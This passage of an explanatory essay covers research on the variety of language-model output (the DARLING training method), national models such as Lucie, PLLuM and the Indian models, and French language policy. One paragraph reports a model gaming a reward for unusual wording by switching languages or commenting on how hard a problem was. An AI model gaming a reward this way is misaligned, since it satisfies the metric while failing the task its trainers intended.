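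Li and colleagues compared this with other ways of rewarding variety. One, called DivPO, takes the good answers to each request and trains the model to prefer the most unusual of them over the most ordinary. Another gives extra reward to answers that the model was unlikely to write. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Distinct answers out of ten | Win rate on general requests | Creative writing score |
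|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| Quality reward only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| Extra reward for unlikely answers | 3.53 | 45.6% | 724 |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | 639 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |

DARLING kept the variety that the quality reward had removed, and other language models judged its answers the best. The 70-billion-parameter model went from 2.95 distinct answers to 4.26. Li and colleagues think that trying more kinds of answer during training helps the model find better ones. On competition mathematics, where a program can check the result, DARLING also beat a reward for correctness alone. Its first-attempt score was 3.5 points higher for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points higher for a 14-billion-parameter one.

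Unlike a request for a list, this training helps people who each ask only once. Before it, the larger Llama recommended Amazon in all four of its printed answers to a question about where to buy a leather wallet. Afterwards it named Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, an Australian brand. All three brands still come from English-speaking countries.

Li and colleagues report no tests of DARLING on writing in languages other than English, and the method may not transfer easily. Its classifier was trained on judgements about meaning, so it would probably treat *casse-tête* and *puzzle*, or *aussi* and *également*, as equivalent. DARLING might therefore give French readers more kinds of story, all in the same register.

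Li and colleagues tried rewarding unusual wording instead, giving credit for four-word sequences that no other answer contained. The model gave 3.59 distinct answers, fewer than with DARLING. On mathematics problems, it often earned the credit by writing in another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. A French assistant trained with such a reward could score well by slipping into English. A reward for stylistic variety in French would need a check that the text is still good French, and probably judges who know more than one variety of French.

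### Models with more French in them

Most widely used models were trained on very little French, so the obvious remedy is to increase its share of the training data. Four developers with ties to French-speaking countries have taken different approaches.

- Lucie, which the French company Linagora and its partners released in 2025, has about as much French as English in its pretraining text, roughly a third each. The rest is mostly other European languages and computer code.
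- In Gaperon, French makes up 39% of the combined French and English text.
- Apertus, a 2025 model by Swiss public universities and their national supercomputing centre, took about 40% of its pretraining text from languages other than English. More than a thousand languages share that 40%, so French, one of Switzerland's official languages, has only a part of it.
- Mistral, the best-known French developer, hasn't published the mix of languages for its main models.

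Developers usually test such models on accuracy, for example with exam questions in French. Nobody seems to have measured the variety, style or default frames of what Lucie, Gaperon and Apertus write. In the thirteen-language study, Mistral's models were among the more varied families, although each still varied less than people did. Mistral Large's imitations of French novelists were the easiest to recognise, and its answers to survey questions about values resembled those of American and Chinese models. Mistral's training mix is unknown, so these results don't show how a larger share of French in the training data affects a model's writing or values.

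### For and against national models

One argument for national models is Takase and Honda's finding that models knew more about Japanese culture the more Japanese text they were trained on. They also tested a cheaper approach, continuing the pretraining of existing English-heavy models in Japanese. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a Japanese general knowledge test from 30.7% to 58.3%. But a model built from scratch would gain about as much from the same amount of Japanese training, so starting from an existing model did not reduce the amount needed. One adapted version of Qwen 2.5 lost three points on the test, and another improved on culture but dropped from 76.0% to 32.8% on school mathematics in Japanese.

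A national team can also control the later stages of training. For PLLuM, a family of models that Poland's digital ministry funded in 2024, developers continued pretraining Llama and Mistral models on about 150 billion tokens, mostly to improve their Polish. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) reports that early versions still switched between Polish and English conventions in formal e-mails. In Polish, the text after the greeting starts with a small letter, and no comma follows the closing phrase. Fewer than 100 well-written example e-mails were enough to make the models follow these rules.

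The team wrote or edited about half of its training examples by hand and took only 7% from other language models, because copying a stronger model's answers also copies its habits. Pęzik and colleagues print a Polish e-mail in the style of GPT-4 that opens by hoping the message finds the professor in good health, a formula that sounds wrong in Polish. (*J'espère que ce message vous trouve en bonne santé* is the same borrowing in French.)

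The e-mail example supports local training, but the correction made the models' e-mails less varied as well as more Polish. Real Polish e-mails use both capitalization styles, and so did the early models. After the correction, the models always followed the style guide.

The strongest evidence against expecting much from national models comes from India. *Fluent but Foreign* compared six Indian models with six global ones on opinion surveys, cultural facts and etiquette, and found that the Indian models matched Indian norms no better than the global ones. An average American respondent was closer to Indian values than any of the Indian models, and regional training sometimes reduced the original model's knowledge. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of culturally grounded text, above all in pretraining, and call for datasets that communities write themselves. French has much more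 text than most Indian languages, so the result may not carry over fully. But several of the Indian models were built from global ones, as PLLuM was, and a French model made the same way would have the same starting point.

A national model might not protect the variety among all French speakers. In the Meta survey, people within France differed from one another far more than France differed from Italy or India, so a model adjusted to the average French person would still miss many French people. A model with excellent Parisian French could serve people in Quebec or Dakar worse than a global model. And if the association Davey and colleagues found holds, a model that learns French better may give more uniform answers in it.

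French policy has so far focused on ensuring that French is used. The ministère de la Culture's *Rapport au Parlement sur la langue française* (2025) ranks French seventh among the languages used online, down from fourth in 2021. In a survey it cites, more than half of French people said their language was threatened, and 83% thought English borrowings were becoming more common. The main law in this area, the 1994 *loi Toubon*, guarantees people the use of French in contracts, advertising and public services. An assistant that writes smooth but translated-sounding French would meet that standard.

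The ministry's newer projects relate more directly to variety. They include a language technology centre in Villers-Cotterêts; LANGU:IA, a programme for French-speaking AI; and a European alliance for language technologies, which the report links to Europe's independence in AI. Another project, Compar:IA, is a public website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. According to the report, it is meant to promote the diversity of French-speaking cultures in chat models.

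Compar:IA could supply the French preference data that Community Alignment lacks, with requests that people wrote in French themselves. But the Meta experiments suggest that if the two models give nearly the same answer in the same register, a vote between them reveals very little about what a reader in Liège or Abidjan would have preferred. The votes would be more informative if the site sometimes had models write answers that deliberately differed in both their French and their values.
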